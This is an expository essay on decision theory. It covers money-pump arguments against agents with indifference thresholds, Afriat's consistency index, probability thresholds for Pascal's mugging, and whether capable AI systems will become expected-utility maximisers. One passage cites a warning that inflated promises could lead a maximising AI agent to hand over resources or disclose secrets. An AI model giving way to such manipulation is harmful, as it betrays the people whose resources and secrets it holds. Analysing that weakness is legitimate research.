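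According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), such a case proves that some preferences are irrational only if an otherwise rational agent with those preferences must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. The pump above is non-forcing, because an agent that is indifferent between a and c may keep a. Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps an implausible way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter can't count on the agent to cooperate.

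A machine may be easier to exploit than this suggests. If it settles ties by tossing a coin and the trader can repeat an offer at no cost, it will accept each downward swap after two offers on average. The trader then needs about five offers, including the last one, to collect 0.3. The machine also loses if it stops halfway, because c is worth 0.75 less than a.

### Three attempts to force the agent's hand

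To turn this into a forcing pump, the trader needs the agent to want every swap, not just tolerate it. One way is to add a small bonus. If the agent is indifferent between a and c, it should prefer c plus a penny to a. Once it has c, it should likewise prefer b plus a penny to c.

This works if a and c are exactly equal in value, but not against an agent that ignores differences below a threshold. That agent will prefer c plus a bonus over a only if c and the bonus are together worth more than 2.5, so the bonus must exceed 1.75. The second swap needs another bonus of the same size, so the trader would give away more than 3.5 to collect less than 0.5. Gustafsson concedes that the argument partly assumes its conclusion by assuming that any bonus will break an indifference.

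George Schumm proposed another method in 1987, using options that differ in several respects. Suppose a shopping agent compares three laptops, whose speed, battery and screen contribute the following amounts of utility.

| Laptop | Speed | Battery | Screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Y | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Z | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

If the agent compares the laptops feature by feature and ignores differences of 1 or less, it prefers X to Y for its speed, Y to Z for its battery and Z to X for its screen. In each comparison it sees one clear advantage and no disadvantages. Its preferences are therefore cyclic, as a forcing pump requires. An agent that first adds up each laptop's utilities gets 2.25 for all three and is indifferent among them. The method therefore works only on agents that apply the threshold to each feature separately. Sven Ove Hansson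 and Gustafsson both pointed out that it also requires the same pattern of unnoticed differences in all three features.

In a 2010 paper, Gustafsson replaced the features with uncertain events. Suppose the table's columns are three possible states of the world instead of speed, battery and screen, and X, Y and Z are lotteries that pay the amount shown in whichever state occurs. Gustafsson assumed a dominance principle, which says that an agent must prefer one lottery to another if the first is at least as good in every state and better in some state with positive probability. X is better than Y in the first state, and the agent is indifferent between their payoffs in the other two, so it must prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, it must prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

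If the states are equally likely, each lottery has an expected utility of 0.75. An agent that applies ε to expected utility is indifferent among all three and avoids the circle, but only by rejecting the dominance principle. Changing the probabilities doesn't help the trader, because this agent prefers one lottery to another only if the first has an expected utility more than ε higher, and a series of increases can't return to its starting point.

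The agent has a good reason to reject dominance here, even though doing so sounds like a serious concession. X is worth 1.5 more than Y in the first state and 0.75 less in each of the others, so the losses that the agent doesn't notice exactly cancel the gain. The principle is persuasive when "at least as good" rules out a loss, but an agent that ignores differences below a threshold can count X as at least as good as Y even where X is slightly worse. This reply is more convincing for a program that has calculated the expected utilities before applying ε, and so has the figures to justify it, than for a coffee drinker who has only her sense of taste to go on.

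Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but finds two limits to its use. First, the agent may give one of the states a probability of zero. If that is the first state, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer X to Y, and its preferences no longer form a circle. A trader can't fix this by promising a fair roulette wheel, because the agent may not believe the promise.

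Second, the agent's preferences may depend on which state occurs. Mongin's example is a rock climber who doesn't know how fit he will be next year. If he is in excellent form, he will find three particular mountains equally dull, and if he is in mediocre form, he will find them equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if his form is fair, but still be indifferent between the middle one and either of the others. Lotteries based on his fitness then produce only one of the three strict preferences needed for a circle. Mongin concludes that Gustafsson's argument is valid but doesn't apply to every case of intransitive indifference.

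All three attempts fail against an agent that applies ε only after adding up an option's features and averaging over the possible states. Given their assumptions, they succeed against agents that apply it earlier.

### A tie, a threshold and an incomplete preference

In a further reply, Gustafsson compares agents that a small bonus doesn't sway to agents with incomplete preferences, who neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. His example is someone who finds an apple and an orange too different to compare.

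Three cases differ in how the choice responds to a bonus added to one option. If the two options are exactly tied, any bonus breaks the tie, however small. If the preference is incomplete, some bonuses don't decide the choice, and a larger one isn't guaranteed to. If the chooser is indifferent within a threshold ε, a small bonus may change nothing, but a bonus above 2ε always decides the choice.

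Gustafsson also distinguishes an incomplete preference from a comparison that the agent hasn't yet made. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any of them. Likewise, an agent that would rank two options if it compared them already has a complete preference. The delivery company that hasn't finished simulating its schedules still has complete preferences between them, because it prefers whichever earns more.

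Against incomplete preferences, Gustafsson constructs a forcing pump. Suppose an agent has a free trip to Austin and can't rank it against a trip to Boston, and a dollar or two either way makes no difference. It does prefer each trip to the same trip at a higher price. It knows that it will receive up to four offers, and that accepting one ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep Austin.
2. Pay $2 and keep Austin.
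3. Swap Austin for Boston.
4. Swap Austin for Boston and pay $1.

The agent reasons backwards. At the fourth offer it might accept or refuse, since it doesn't prefer either result. At the third, refusing might therefore leave it with Boston minus $1, which is worse than Boston, and can't lead to anything it prefers to Boston, so a cautious agent takes Boston. At the second offer, it is then choosing between Austin minus $2 and Boston, and again it might go either way. At the first offer, refusing might lead it to pay $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to paying $1. So it pays $1 for a trip it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

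An agent that applies one fixed threshold to everything is not open to the same pump, although Gustafsson suggests that indifference which survives small payments is. The pump works only if the agent prefers Boston to Boston with a payment, so the payment must be worth more than ε. The agent must also be indifferent between Boston with that payment and Austin, so these are at most ε apart. Boston must therefore be worth more than Austin. By the same reasoning, the first two offers require Austin with a payment to be worth more than Boston. Austin with a payment would then be worth more than Austin alone, which is impossible.

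A common design is vulnerable to the pump, though. A travel agent program might treat different flights as equal when they are within ε of each other, but always choose the cheaper of two tickets for the same flight. Its preferences then have the pattern the pump requires, and if it also reasons as cautiously as Gustafsson recommends, it will pay the dollar.

### Two rules for trading

How an agent with a threshold fares depends heavily on what it does when it is indifferent. Suppose two agents have the same utilities and the same threshold, ε = 1. One accepts any swap that loses no more than ε, and the other swaps only for a gain of more than ε.

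The first chooser can lose utility without limit. A hundred swaps that each lose 0.9 leave it 90 worse off, even if the trader charges nothing. The second chooser refuses all of these swaps. It accepts only swaps that raise its utility by more than 1, so it can never return to an earlier holding with less money.

If the second agent gets a hundred separate chances to gain 0.9, it refuses every one and forgoes a total of 90. A coin-tossing agent accepts about half of the swaps in either case.

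| Rule | A hundred swaps that each lose 0.9 | A hundred separate swaps that each gain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any loss up to ε | −90 | +90 |
| Move only for a gain above ε | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin within ε | about −45 | about +45 |
| Maximise | 0 | +90 |

The second agent loses this much only if the gains are separate. If the offers are successive improvements to a single item, it refuses the first, worth 0.9, but accepts the second, which is 1.8 better than what it has. It would also accept all hundred gains in one package worth 90. Its choices therefore depend on how someone divides the offers and on where it starts. An agent that starts with *a* keeps it, while one that starts with *c* refuses to exchange it for *a*.

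Money-pump arguments don't show that this behaviour is irrational. Gustafsson treats paying for what one could keep for free as a sign of irrationality, but he doesn't say the same of every failure to collect a sure benefit. He shows that even agents with faultless preferences must forgo some benefit when the offers never end and each is better than the last. However, the second agent loses out in a finite series of offers, where a maximiser would not.

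Whether refusing is a mistake depends on how much utility each swap uses up in time and paperwork. If it uses up 1 unit, a hundred swaps that each gain 0.9 would leave the agent 10 units worse off, and the second rule simply maximises utility after counting the time and paperwork. If it uses up 0.1, refusing all hundred forgoes a net gain of 80. The first rule is harder to defend. An agent might reasonably skip the work of finding out whether a swap loses 0.9, but if it already knows that the swap is a loss, accepting it saves no work.

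### Measuring a threshold from a shopper's purchases

Economists can estimate a threshold from what people buy. Suppose a shopper spends $100 on basket x on a day when basket y would have cost $95. On another day, after prices change, she spends $100 on y when x would have cost $90. Both times, she could have bought the other basket and had money left over. If she always prefers more to less, no consistent ranking explains both choices.

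In the 1970s, Sydney Afriat proposed a measure of how serious such an inconsistency is. Each purchase normally counts as evidence that the shopper likes her basket at least as much as anything else she could have afforded. Afriat weakened this to anything she could have afforded with a fraction e of the money, and his index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here e is 0.95, because below that the first purchase no longer counts as evidence that she prefers x to y. Economists read 1 − e, here 5%, as the share of her money that she wastes compared with a fully rational shopper. A trader could exploit the inconsistency by buying each basket where it is cheaper and selling it to her where she pays $100, making $15 on her $200 of spending.

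Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, showed that the same number measures a threshold. Suppose the shopper notices that one basket is better than another of the same composition only if it is at least λ times as large. The smallest λ that can explain her purchases is the just-noticeable difference, and

e = 1/λ.

For this shopper, λ is about 1.053, so she behaves as if a basket had to be 5.3% larger before she noticed the improvement. This threshold is a ratio, like many thresholds in human perception, but it becomes a fixed gap if utility is the logarithm of a basket's size. A λ of 1.053 then corresponds to an ε of about 0.05.

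Dziewulski applied this to an experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two assets. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. Of the participants, 80% made choices inconsistent with maximising any utility that rises with the amounts bought. The median λ was 1.075, which corresponds to wasting about 7% of the budget, and the mean was 1.18. In Dziewulski's earlier study of grocery purchases, 396 of 494 households were inconsistent, and their median λ was about 1.07.

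These figures depend on the worst contradictions in a person's choices, because a single threshold has to explain all the choices. When Dziewulski let the threshold vary from one choice to the next, the median participant in the Dutch experiment needed an average threshold of only 0.5%. Most of the choices were therefore close to consistent, and a few were much less so.

The equivalence also means that we can't tell from the purchases alone whether the shopper failed to notice a difference, didn't bother to look or made a slip. Choi and colleagues found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency. This correlation doesn't show that being better at telling options apart made them richer. A designer could still use the index to audit a purchasing agent, by calculating it from a log of the agent's choices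 and comparing the implied waste with the computation the threshold saves.

### Looking ahead, remembering and sticking to a plan

Looking ahead does little to protect an agent from a pump if it applies its threshold to everything. The agent can foresee that going from a to c to b will end with a payment of 0.3 to get a back. But it is indifferent between a and a minus 0.3, so it has no reason to refuse the first swap. It would refuse only if it foresaw a total loss above 1, for example because it knew that four rounds were coming.

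Even an agent that plans ahead can be exploited if its preferences run in a circle, as Gustafsson shows with his Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the shopping agent that compares laptops feature by feature owns X. A trader offers to let it keep X for a small fee. If it refuses, the trader will offer Y for X, and if it refuses that too, Z for X. The agent knows all this in advance. It knows that it would accept Z at the last step, because it prefers Z to X. At the second step it would therefore be choosing between Y and Z, and would take Y. So at the first step it is choosing between Y and keeping X for a fee. It prefers X even after the fee, so it pays to keep a laptop it already owns.

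The obvious reply is that the agent should plan to refuse every offer and then do so, which philosophers call resolute choice. This conflicts with an assumption behind Gustafsson's pumps, that what an agent should choose at any point depends only on the options still open to it. Gustafsson answers several versions of the reply. If the agent sticks to the plan while preferring to abandon it, it is choosing what it likes less, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, its original preferences needed changing, as the money-pump argument claims. If the plan makes the agent unable to accept later offers, the agent has an option to bind itself that the original problem didn't include. And if the agent cares about keeping to its plans or about not being pumped, it is giving weight to opportunities that are already lost, as people do when they finish a bad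 meal because they have paid for it.

In one version, the agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it, so it never acts against a preference. This doesn't help the laptop buyer, who prefers to depart, but it would let the traveller keep Austin for free. Gustafsson replies that when neither option is preferred, he can't see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan, so the traveller can't treat keeping to the plan as a requirement of rationality.

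That answer has less force for someone designing a machine. The designer needs the machine to keep reliably to the plan and lose nothing by doing so, but doesn't need to prove that departing from the plan would be irrational. For an agent with a fixed threshold, a simple rule meets both conditions. The agent keeps a record of the best holding it has ever given up, and refuses any swap that would leave it more than ε below that. In the original pump, it may swap a for c, but it then refuses b, which is worth 1.5 less than a.

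The rule never makes the agent refuse something it prefers. Let m be the value of the best holding the agent has given up. Its present holding is worth at least m − ε, so anything it prefers to this is worth more than m, and the rule allows it. With the rule, the agent can never fall more than ε below its best past holding, whereas without it the agent's losses have no limit. The agent has to keep a single record covering everything it owns. If it kept a separate record for each of a hundred items, a trader could take up to ε on every one.

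### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and later Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in different versions, that capable AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers. They reasoned that agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory can be exploited, which makes them less competent, so developers and competition will remove the violations. If this is right, intransitive indifference in machines would be temporary.

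Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the argument. He points out that companies under strong competitive pressure often let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Either nobody exploits this, or the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is very useful. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. Someone who meets these conditions can usually take advantage of the agent in another way, by lying to it or threatening it, and satisfying the axioms does not protect it against that. An agent seeking full immunity would also have to approximate maximising expected utility over a detailed model of the world, because doing so exactly is computationally intractable. That effort could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding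 of financial markets. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in situations that they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

Researchers also disagree about how far the axioms can be defended for AI. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no exploitation argument shows that advanced AI will have complete preferences. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how such systems behave, but he doesn't try to settle the matter. He argues that we could predict little about what a system will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility, because any behaviour fits some choice of utilities and probabilities. For example, a trading program that refuses to break the law for money could still be maximising expected utility if it assigns utility to following the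 law as well as to profit.

Bales's case is strongest for the axioms as a whole, where full compliance takes a lot of computation. The problem with a value threshold is much easier to fix. Software that accepts any loss below a fixed ε is easy to exploit once traders learn ε, and Bales himself notes that access to an AI system's source code might make some forms of exploitation more likely. The software can also lose when nobody is trying to exploit it, if its suppliers keep substituting slightly worse goods. An agent can avoid these losses without a complete theory of rational choice, either by refusing swaps that it knows to be losses or by remembering the best position it has given up. Both take far less computation than maximising over every possible future.

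## An agent that treats tiny probabilities as zero

A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life in return. Pascal is nearly sure that the stranger is lying. But if he gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, and values every happy day equally, his expected gain from paying is a million happy days, so he would pay if he maximised expected value. If he doubts the promise more than that, the stranger can promise more days. Nick Bostrom published this case in 2009 as Pascal's mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines resisting it by treating very small probabilities as zero.

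The same kind of offer could steer a machine. Suppose an action would lose an agent c units of value, and the agent assigns probability p to a promise being kept. Any promised reward worth more than c/p then makes the action look worthwhile, even if the person making the promise never delivers. Razdan warns in *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint on AI agents, that someone could use such promises to make a maximiser hand over resources or disclose secrets. The agent is safe if p falls fast enough as the promises grow. For example, if doubling a promise cuts its probability to a third, larger promises have less expected value than smaller ones. But this would have to hold for every promise anyone might invent.

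Under the simplest rule with a probability threshold t, the agent drops every outcome less likely than t and averages the rest:

value of an option = Σ P(O) u(O) / Σ P(O), with both sums over outcomes O for which P(O) ≥ t.

Dividing by the second sum rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. If t is one in a billion, Pascal keeps his money because he treats the chance that the stranger is honest as zero.

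Ignoring small gaps in expected utility would not have helped him, because the gap is a million days. An agent with a value threshold of ε gives up at most ε of expected utility in any one choice. With a probability threshold, the agent can lose any amount, because the outcome it ignores can be arbitrarily good or bad and may account for nearly all of the option's expected utility.

### Choosing the number

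In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities to deal with a puzzle now called the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. Each possible value of n adds $1 to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite, though few people would pay much to play.

Kosonen lists very different thresholds that later writers proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton would pay about $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, and from that price he derives a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. With Monton's threshold, Pascal still hands over his money if he thinks the stranger has a one-in-a-trillion chance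 of keeping his promise.

In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen describes a series of offers that makes any threshold look odd. A man has one year to live. The devil offers him ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. The next offer is a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each offer multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems better than the last. After 50,000 trades, the man's chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹.

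With a threshold of 1%, the man would accept 4,602 trades and refuse the next. That refusal is hard to defend because he gives up a reward ten times as large to avoid a 0.1% reduction in his chance of survival. He also stops far too late, since by then he has a 99% chance of dying at once. A higher threshold would stop him sooner, but it would also make him ignore ordinary risks he ought to consider.

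### Paying to prevent one's own later choice

Suppose the threshold is 1% and an agent can choose between a 2% chance of 1,000 and a guaranteed 5. Since 2% is above the threshold, the agent values the gamble at 20 and prefers it.

Both prizes are now behind a gate that opens with a probability of 0.4. If it stays shut, the agent gets nothing. The gamble now gives a 0.8% chance of 1,000, which the agent treats as worth 0. The other option gives a 40% chance of 5, which it values at 2, so it now prefers that option. An expected-value maximiser would value the two at 8 and 2 and still prefer the gamble.

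This reversal violates an axiom of expected utility theory called Independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, the axiom requires it also to prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets the same thing otherwise. Kosonen shows that a trader can exploit the violation. Applied to this example, her money pump has three steps:

1. The agent holds a ticket that pays 5 if the gate opens. It knows that if the gate does open, a trader will offer to swap the 5 for the gamble at no charge.
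2. Before anyone knows whether the gate will open, the trader offers to cancel that later swap for a fee of 0.5.
3. The agent reasons backwards. Once the gate is open, it would prefer the gamble and accept the swap. Keeping the swap available therefore amounts to holding a 0.8% chance of 1,000, which it values at 0. Paying the fee leaves it with a ticket worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it pays.

The agent could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers. Instead, it ends up 0.5 worse off whether or not the gate opens, and it would have paid any fee below 2.

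One way out is resolute choice, in which the agent plans to refuse the swap and keeps to the plan. That seems sensible in this example, because the agent ends up with a sure 5. In Kosonen's own example, though, an agent with a threshold of 1.5% has a 98% chance of getting $1 whatever it does. In the remaining 2% of cases, it must choose between nothing and an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000. At the start, the loss has a probability of only 1%, so the agent ignores it. Planning to gamble is then worth $1, while planning to take nothing is worth $0.98. A resolute agent that finds itself in the 2% case will therefore accept an even chance of losing a million dollars, and would do so however large the loss was. Kosonen considers this untenable, even for someone who believes in sticking to plans.

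An agent that rejects resolute choice has a similar problem if it can lock in its later choice for free. It would lock in the gamble before finding out whether it was in the 2% case, actively avoiding free information, which never hurts a maximiser.

The agent could also apply its threshold to gains and losses relative to what it already holds. In Kosonen's example, the reversal disappears if the agent starts with the risky plan, but returns if someone offers it the plan as something new. This method doesn't help at the gate. Compared with the ticket it holds, a later swap would give the agent a 39.2% chance of losing 5 and a 0.8% chance of gaining 995. It ignores the possible gain, calculates an expected loss of about 2, and still pays 0.5 to prevent the swap.

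These results don't show that an agent should let tiny probabilities decide everything. Kosonen describes a money pump that works against agents that do. Suppose such an agent values happy lives without limit and holds a ticket for a version of the St. Petersburg game that pays 2ⁿ + 1 happy lives. Whatever finite prize it wins, it will pay $100 to exchange the prize for a fresh play of the ordinary game, which it values above any finite number of lives. Because it foresees this, it pays $50 in advance to bind itself to keep its prize, though it could have kept the prize for free by refusing every offer.

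An agent avoids both pumps if it maximises expected utility and its utilities have an upper and a lower limit. But if the upper limit is very high, the agent may still pay the mugger. If it is low, an agent that thinks the world is already near the limit will see almost no value in saving many more lives.

### How finely the agent divides the outcomes

The simplest rule can also give different answers to the same problem, depending on how someone describes it. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of drilling into a wall to hang a painting. One house in 10,000 in the area has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally dangerous. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 15,000. An agent that lists blue and brown asbestos as separate outcomes gives each a probability of 1 in 20,000, ignores both and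 drills. An agent that lists "asbestos" as one outcome gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, counts it and may decide not to drill. A maximiser would make the same decision either way, because splitting an outcome doesn't change what it adds to expected utility.

Always using the most detailed description doesn't solve the problem. The drill could release any of millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and dust. If each mixture's probability is below the threshold, the agent treats them all as having zero probability, and the formula divides zero by zero.

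Kosonen's first repair is to treat equally good outcomes as one outcome. The two kinds of asbestos then count together, but they would count separately again if brown were very slightly less harmful than blue. A better method is tail discounting, in which the agent orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, cuts a probability of t from each end and averages the rest. The asbestos outcomes are at the bad end, and their total probability is 1 in 10,000. If t is 1 in 15,000, a probability of 1 in 30,000 remains after the cut, so the agent still counts the danger, at about a third of its proper weight.

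Tail discounting also avoids some plainly bad choices. Suppose the threshold is 3%, and compare two lotteries.

| Lottery | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 | Value under the simplest rule | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | $5.05 | $6.00 |
| B | 49% | 2% | $5.00 | $6.90 |

B is better than A, because the only difference is that B replaces a 1% chance of $10 with a 1% chance of $100. An agent using the simplest rule ignores the $100 prizes and chooses A. Using the ignored prizes to break ties wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't value A and B equally. Under tail discounting, A and B have the same value, about $5.10, so an agent that breaks ties by expected value chooses B.

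An agent that uses tail discounting still has a problem in the gate case. After cutting 1% of the probability from each end of the outcome distribution, it values the 2% chance of 1,000 at about 10, which is more than 5, but it still values the 0.8% chance at 0.

### Small risks that add up

Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. Suppose each has a 0.9% chance of failing, independently of the others. An agent with a 1% threshold that considers the supports one at a time will ignore each possible failure and move in, even though the roof has a nearly 17% chance of collapsing.

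Tail discounting solves this problem within a single decision, because it counts together all the ways the roof could collapse, which lie at the bad end of the range of outcomes. It doesn't help when the risks belong to separate decisions. Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team uses an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell, in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people can each launch a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting the asteroid. The chance of success is 63% if they all launch, but nobody launches if each person ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million.

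Kosonen considers having the agents assess their choices together, so that no agent ignores its small probability if their combined probability is above the threshold. This distinguishes the asteroid from the mugging. If a million people face the same mugger, their chances don't add up, because he either has magical powers or he doesn't. The drawback is that what one agent ought to do then depends on how many others face a similar choice, even if they are far away and its choice can't affect them.

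Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive to the pharmacy would need one, such as failed brakes, but drawing the only marked ticket from a barrel wouldn't, however many blank tickets there are. On this view, someone fetching painkillers for a friend may ignore the risk of a fatal crash. They may not get the painkillers by entering a stranger in a lottery that kills the holder of the marked ticket, even if the lottery is less likely to kill someone than the drive is.

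The proposal also handles the asbestos case better. "Blue or brown" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so the agent can't make both negligible by separating them. But the same property causes a problem in the damaged roof case. If each support's failure would be abnormal, a collapse would be too, so the agent may ignore a 17% risk. Smith leaves this problem open.

### Trimming once for a whole policy

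In *Anti-Pascaline agent*, Stuart Armstrong proposed an agent that applies its threshold only once, to everything it will ever do. The agent compares policies that each specify a response to every possible situation. For each policy, it finds the utility level that the policy has at most a probability t of exceeding, and counts any higher utility as equal to that level. It treats the worst outcomes the same way, then picks the policy with the highest average adjusted utility.

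Armstrong asked what threshold this agent would give to a subagent that decides on its behalf but applies the threshold to each decision separately. His examples use coupons that cost almost nothing and pay 1 with a small probability. Four of his cases are as follows, with the original agent's threshold set at 1%.

| What the subagent will face | Chance of a payment if it buys, seen from the start | What the original agent wants | Threshold for the subagent |
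|---|---|---|---|
| One coupon with a 0.75% chance | 0.75% | Refuse | Leave at 1% |
| One coupon with a 1.5% chance | 1.5% | Buy | Leave at 1% |
| Two offers of a coupon with a 0.75% chance | About 1.5% | Buy both | Below 0.75% |
| A 50% chance of being offered a coupon with a 1.5% chance | 0.75% | Refuse | Above 1.5% |

The last row shows why the agent sometimes raises a subagent's threshold instead of lowering it to bring the subagent closer to being a maximiser. Once someone offers the subagent the coupon, its chance of a payment is 1.5%, so it would buy with a threshold of 1%. The original agent puts the chance at only 0.75% and wants to prevent the purchase. The trader exploited this same conflict at the gate. Armstrong also proved that the agent will build successors that work just as it does if they will learn only facts irrelevant to its utility.

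Armstrong's agent would not pay the trader. It would refuse both offers and keep the ticket, because that is the best policy open to it. But it avoids the pump by committing itself in advance, so Kosonen's objection to resolute choice applies to it too. With a threshold of 1.5%, it would choose the policy of accepting an even chance of losing a million dollars.

A reader of Armstrong's proposal described a self-driving car that ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000. It would overtake dangerously and probably have a terrible accident within about 10,000 attempts. This is a serious fault if the car checks each manoeuvre separately. If it compared whole policies, it would count the chance of an accident over all its journeys, which is far above the threshold.

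Another reader's objection is harder to answer. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 400, and the agent can give up 1 unit of utility for a 0.5% chance of it. That chance is worth 2 units in expectation, but an agent with a 1% threshold refuses. A utility of 400 is supposed to mean that the outcome is worth this gamble, so if the designers don't want the agent to take it, they should give the outcome a lower utility. Armstrong replied that people's values are firm for everyday events but tentative for extreme ones, and that any limit on utility would be arbitrary too. Tentative values are a reason for caution about extreme outcomes, but they don't favour a probability threshold over a limit on utility. If the outcome's utility were low enough, the agent would refuse the same gamble while still maximising expected utility, so a trader would have no preference reversal to exploit.

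### Rounding down for lack of evidence

Clatterbuck defends a narrower practice. She separates known chances, such as the odds in a fair lottery, from probabilities that express ignorance about how the world works. A ruler marked only in centimetres may show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about probabilities also has limited precision. Clatterbuck argues that when the evidence can't distinguish a very small probability from zero, an agent may treat that probability as zero.

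She illustrates this with an example from Monton. A mugger offers $1 billion tomorrow for a wallet that contains $1, and the victim puts the chance that the mugger will pay at one in a billion. But if the victim keeps the wallet, a second mugger might come along and offer $2 billion for it. Keeping the wallet is the better choice if the chance of getting the $2 billion is more than 1 in 2 billion. The victim has no evidence that could settle whether it is, so a maximiser would have to base its decision on the difference between two numbers it had more or less made up.

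This defence bases the threshold on something outside the agent's values, and it avoids the reversal at the gate. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of winning a prize between 1% and 3%. Behind a gate known to open 40% of the time, the chance is between 0.4% and 1.2%. The range shrinks with the chance but stays clearly above zero, so the agent has no new reason to ignore it. The cut-off therefore depends on how precisely the evidence fixes each probability. An agent may have to count a known chance of one in a billion while ignoring a much larger probability that is only a guess.

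Poor evidence isn't always a reason to round down to zero, however. Suppose the chance that a missile will deflect the asteroid lies somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. That range includes zero, but it also includes a probability high enough to justify launching. Clatterbuck says such cases cast the most doubt on rounding down. She answers that the agent may act on any probability in the range, and should pick a high one here because losing the Earth is much worse than wasting a missile. She finds rounding down more acceptable when an action has many remote possible effects, some good and some bad, and the agent can't tell which are more likely.

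A commenter on Clatterbuck's essay objected that an outcome doesn't become more likely because it would be worse, so choosing a probability by the stakes is a rule about decisions, not evidence. The commenter also objected that the defence replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because someone still has to decide how uncertain an agent must be before it rounds down. Clatterbuck replied to the second objection that she doubted any simple theory could settle the matter. An agent could also move its uncertain estimate towards what is typical of similar cases, as it should with noisy estimates of what its questions are worth. That gives extreme promises less weight without a sudden cut-off, though someone still has to decide which cases are similar.

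Razdan argues that an AI agent should ignore any hypothesis less likely than a serious failure of its own reasoning or perception, because a malfunction would always remain a better explanation of any apparent evidence for the hypothesis. Razdan suggests that the probability of such a failure might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less in a well-designed system.

That is not true in general. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of malfunctioning, and a lottery draws one of ten million numbers. Before the draw, each number is less likely to win than the agent is to malfunction. But when the agent reads the winning number, it should believe the reading. A malfunction could have produced any of the ten million numbers, so the odds are about a million to one that the reading is correct. Razdan's threshold also offers less protection the more reliable the agent is. An agent with a one-in-ten-billion chance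 of malfunctioning would still pay a mugger whose promise it thought had a one-in-a-billion chance of being true.

### Negligible risks in regulation

Risk managers already use probability thresholds. They call a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. They dismiss possible harms below the threshold and fully analyze the rest to see whether they can reduce the risk further.

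Smith describes two ways of setting the threshold. Some advocates use one number in every context, which critics call arbitrary. Others compare the risk with similar risks that people face in daily life. For example, a regulator deciding whether to license a food additive would compare the chance of its worst effect with the everyday chance of an equally serious harm. Martin Peterson, and later Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, objected that everyday risks vary with time and place, and that people don't always ignore them. Lundgren and Stefánsson concluded that ignoring tiny risks is mistaken altogether. Smith thinks the objection has less force against a theory of choice, because the theory can leave the threshold unspecified and we can set it using our judgements about particular cases.

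A regulator could avoid much of the arbitrariness by starting from the cost of the analysis. If a harm would cost L and has a probability of p, analysing it can save at most pL. An analysis that costs c is therefore not worth doing when

p < c/L.

For an analysis that costs $10,000, the threshold probability is 1 in 1,000 for a harm costing $10 million and 1 in a million for one costing $10 billion. If a single analysis covers several risks, the regulator should add up their expected losses and compare the total with the analysis's cost.

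This threshold, c/L, shrinks towards zero as the promised reward grows, so it can't protect an agent from a mugger, who can always name a reward large enough to bring his offer above it. The effort of analysis also doesn't justify ignoring a probability that the agent has already worked out. At the gate, the agent knew that its chance of winning 1,000 was 0.8%, so ignoring that chance saved it no work.

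## Agents content with "good enough" that can rewrite themselves

Most of the thresholds described so far are meant to save an agent the effort of deciding. Some AI safety researchers have instead hoped that a threshold would keep a capable machine from going to extremes when it has almost achieved its goal.

### The last fraction of a percent

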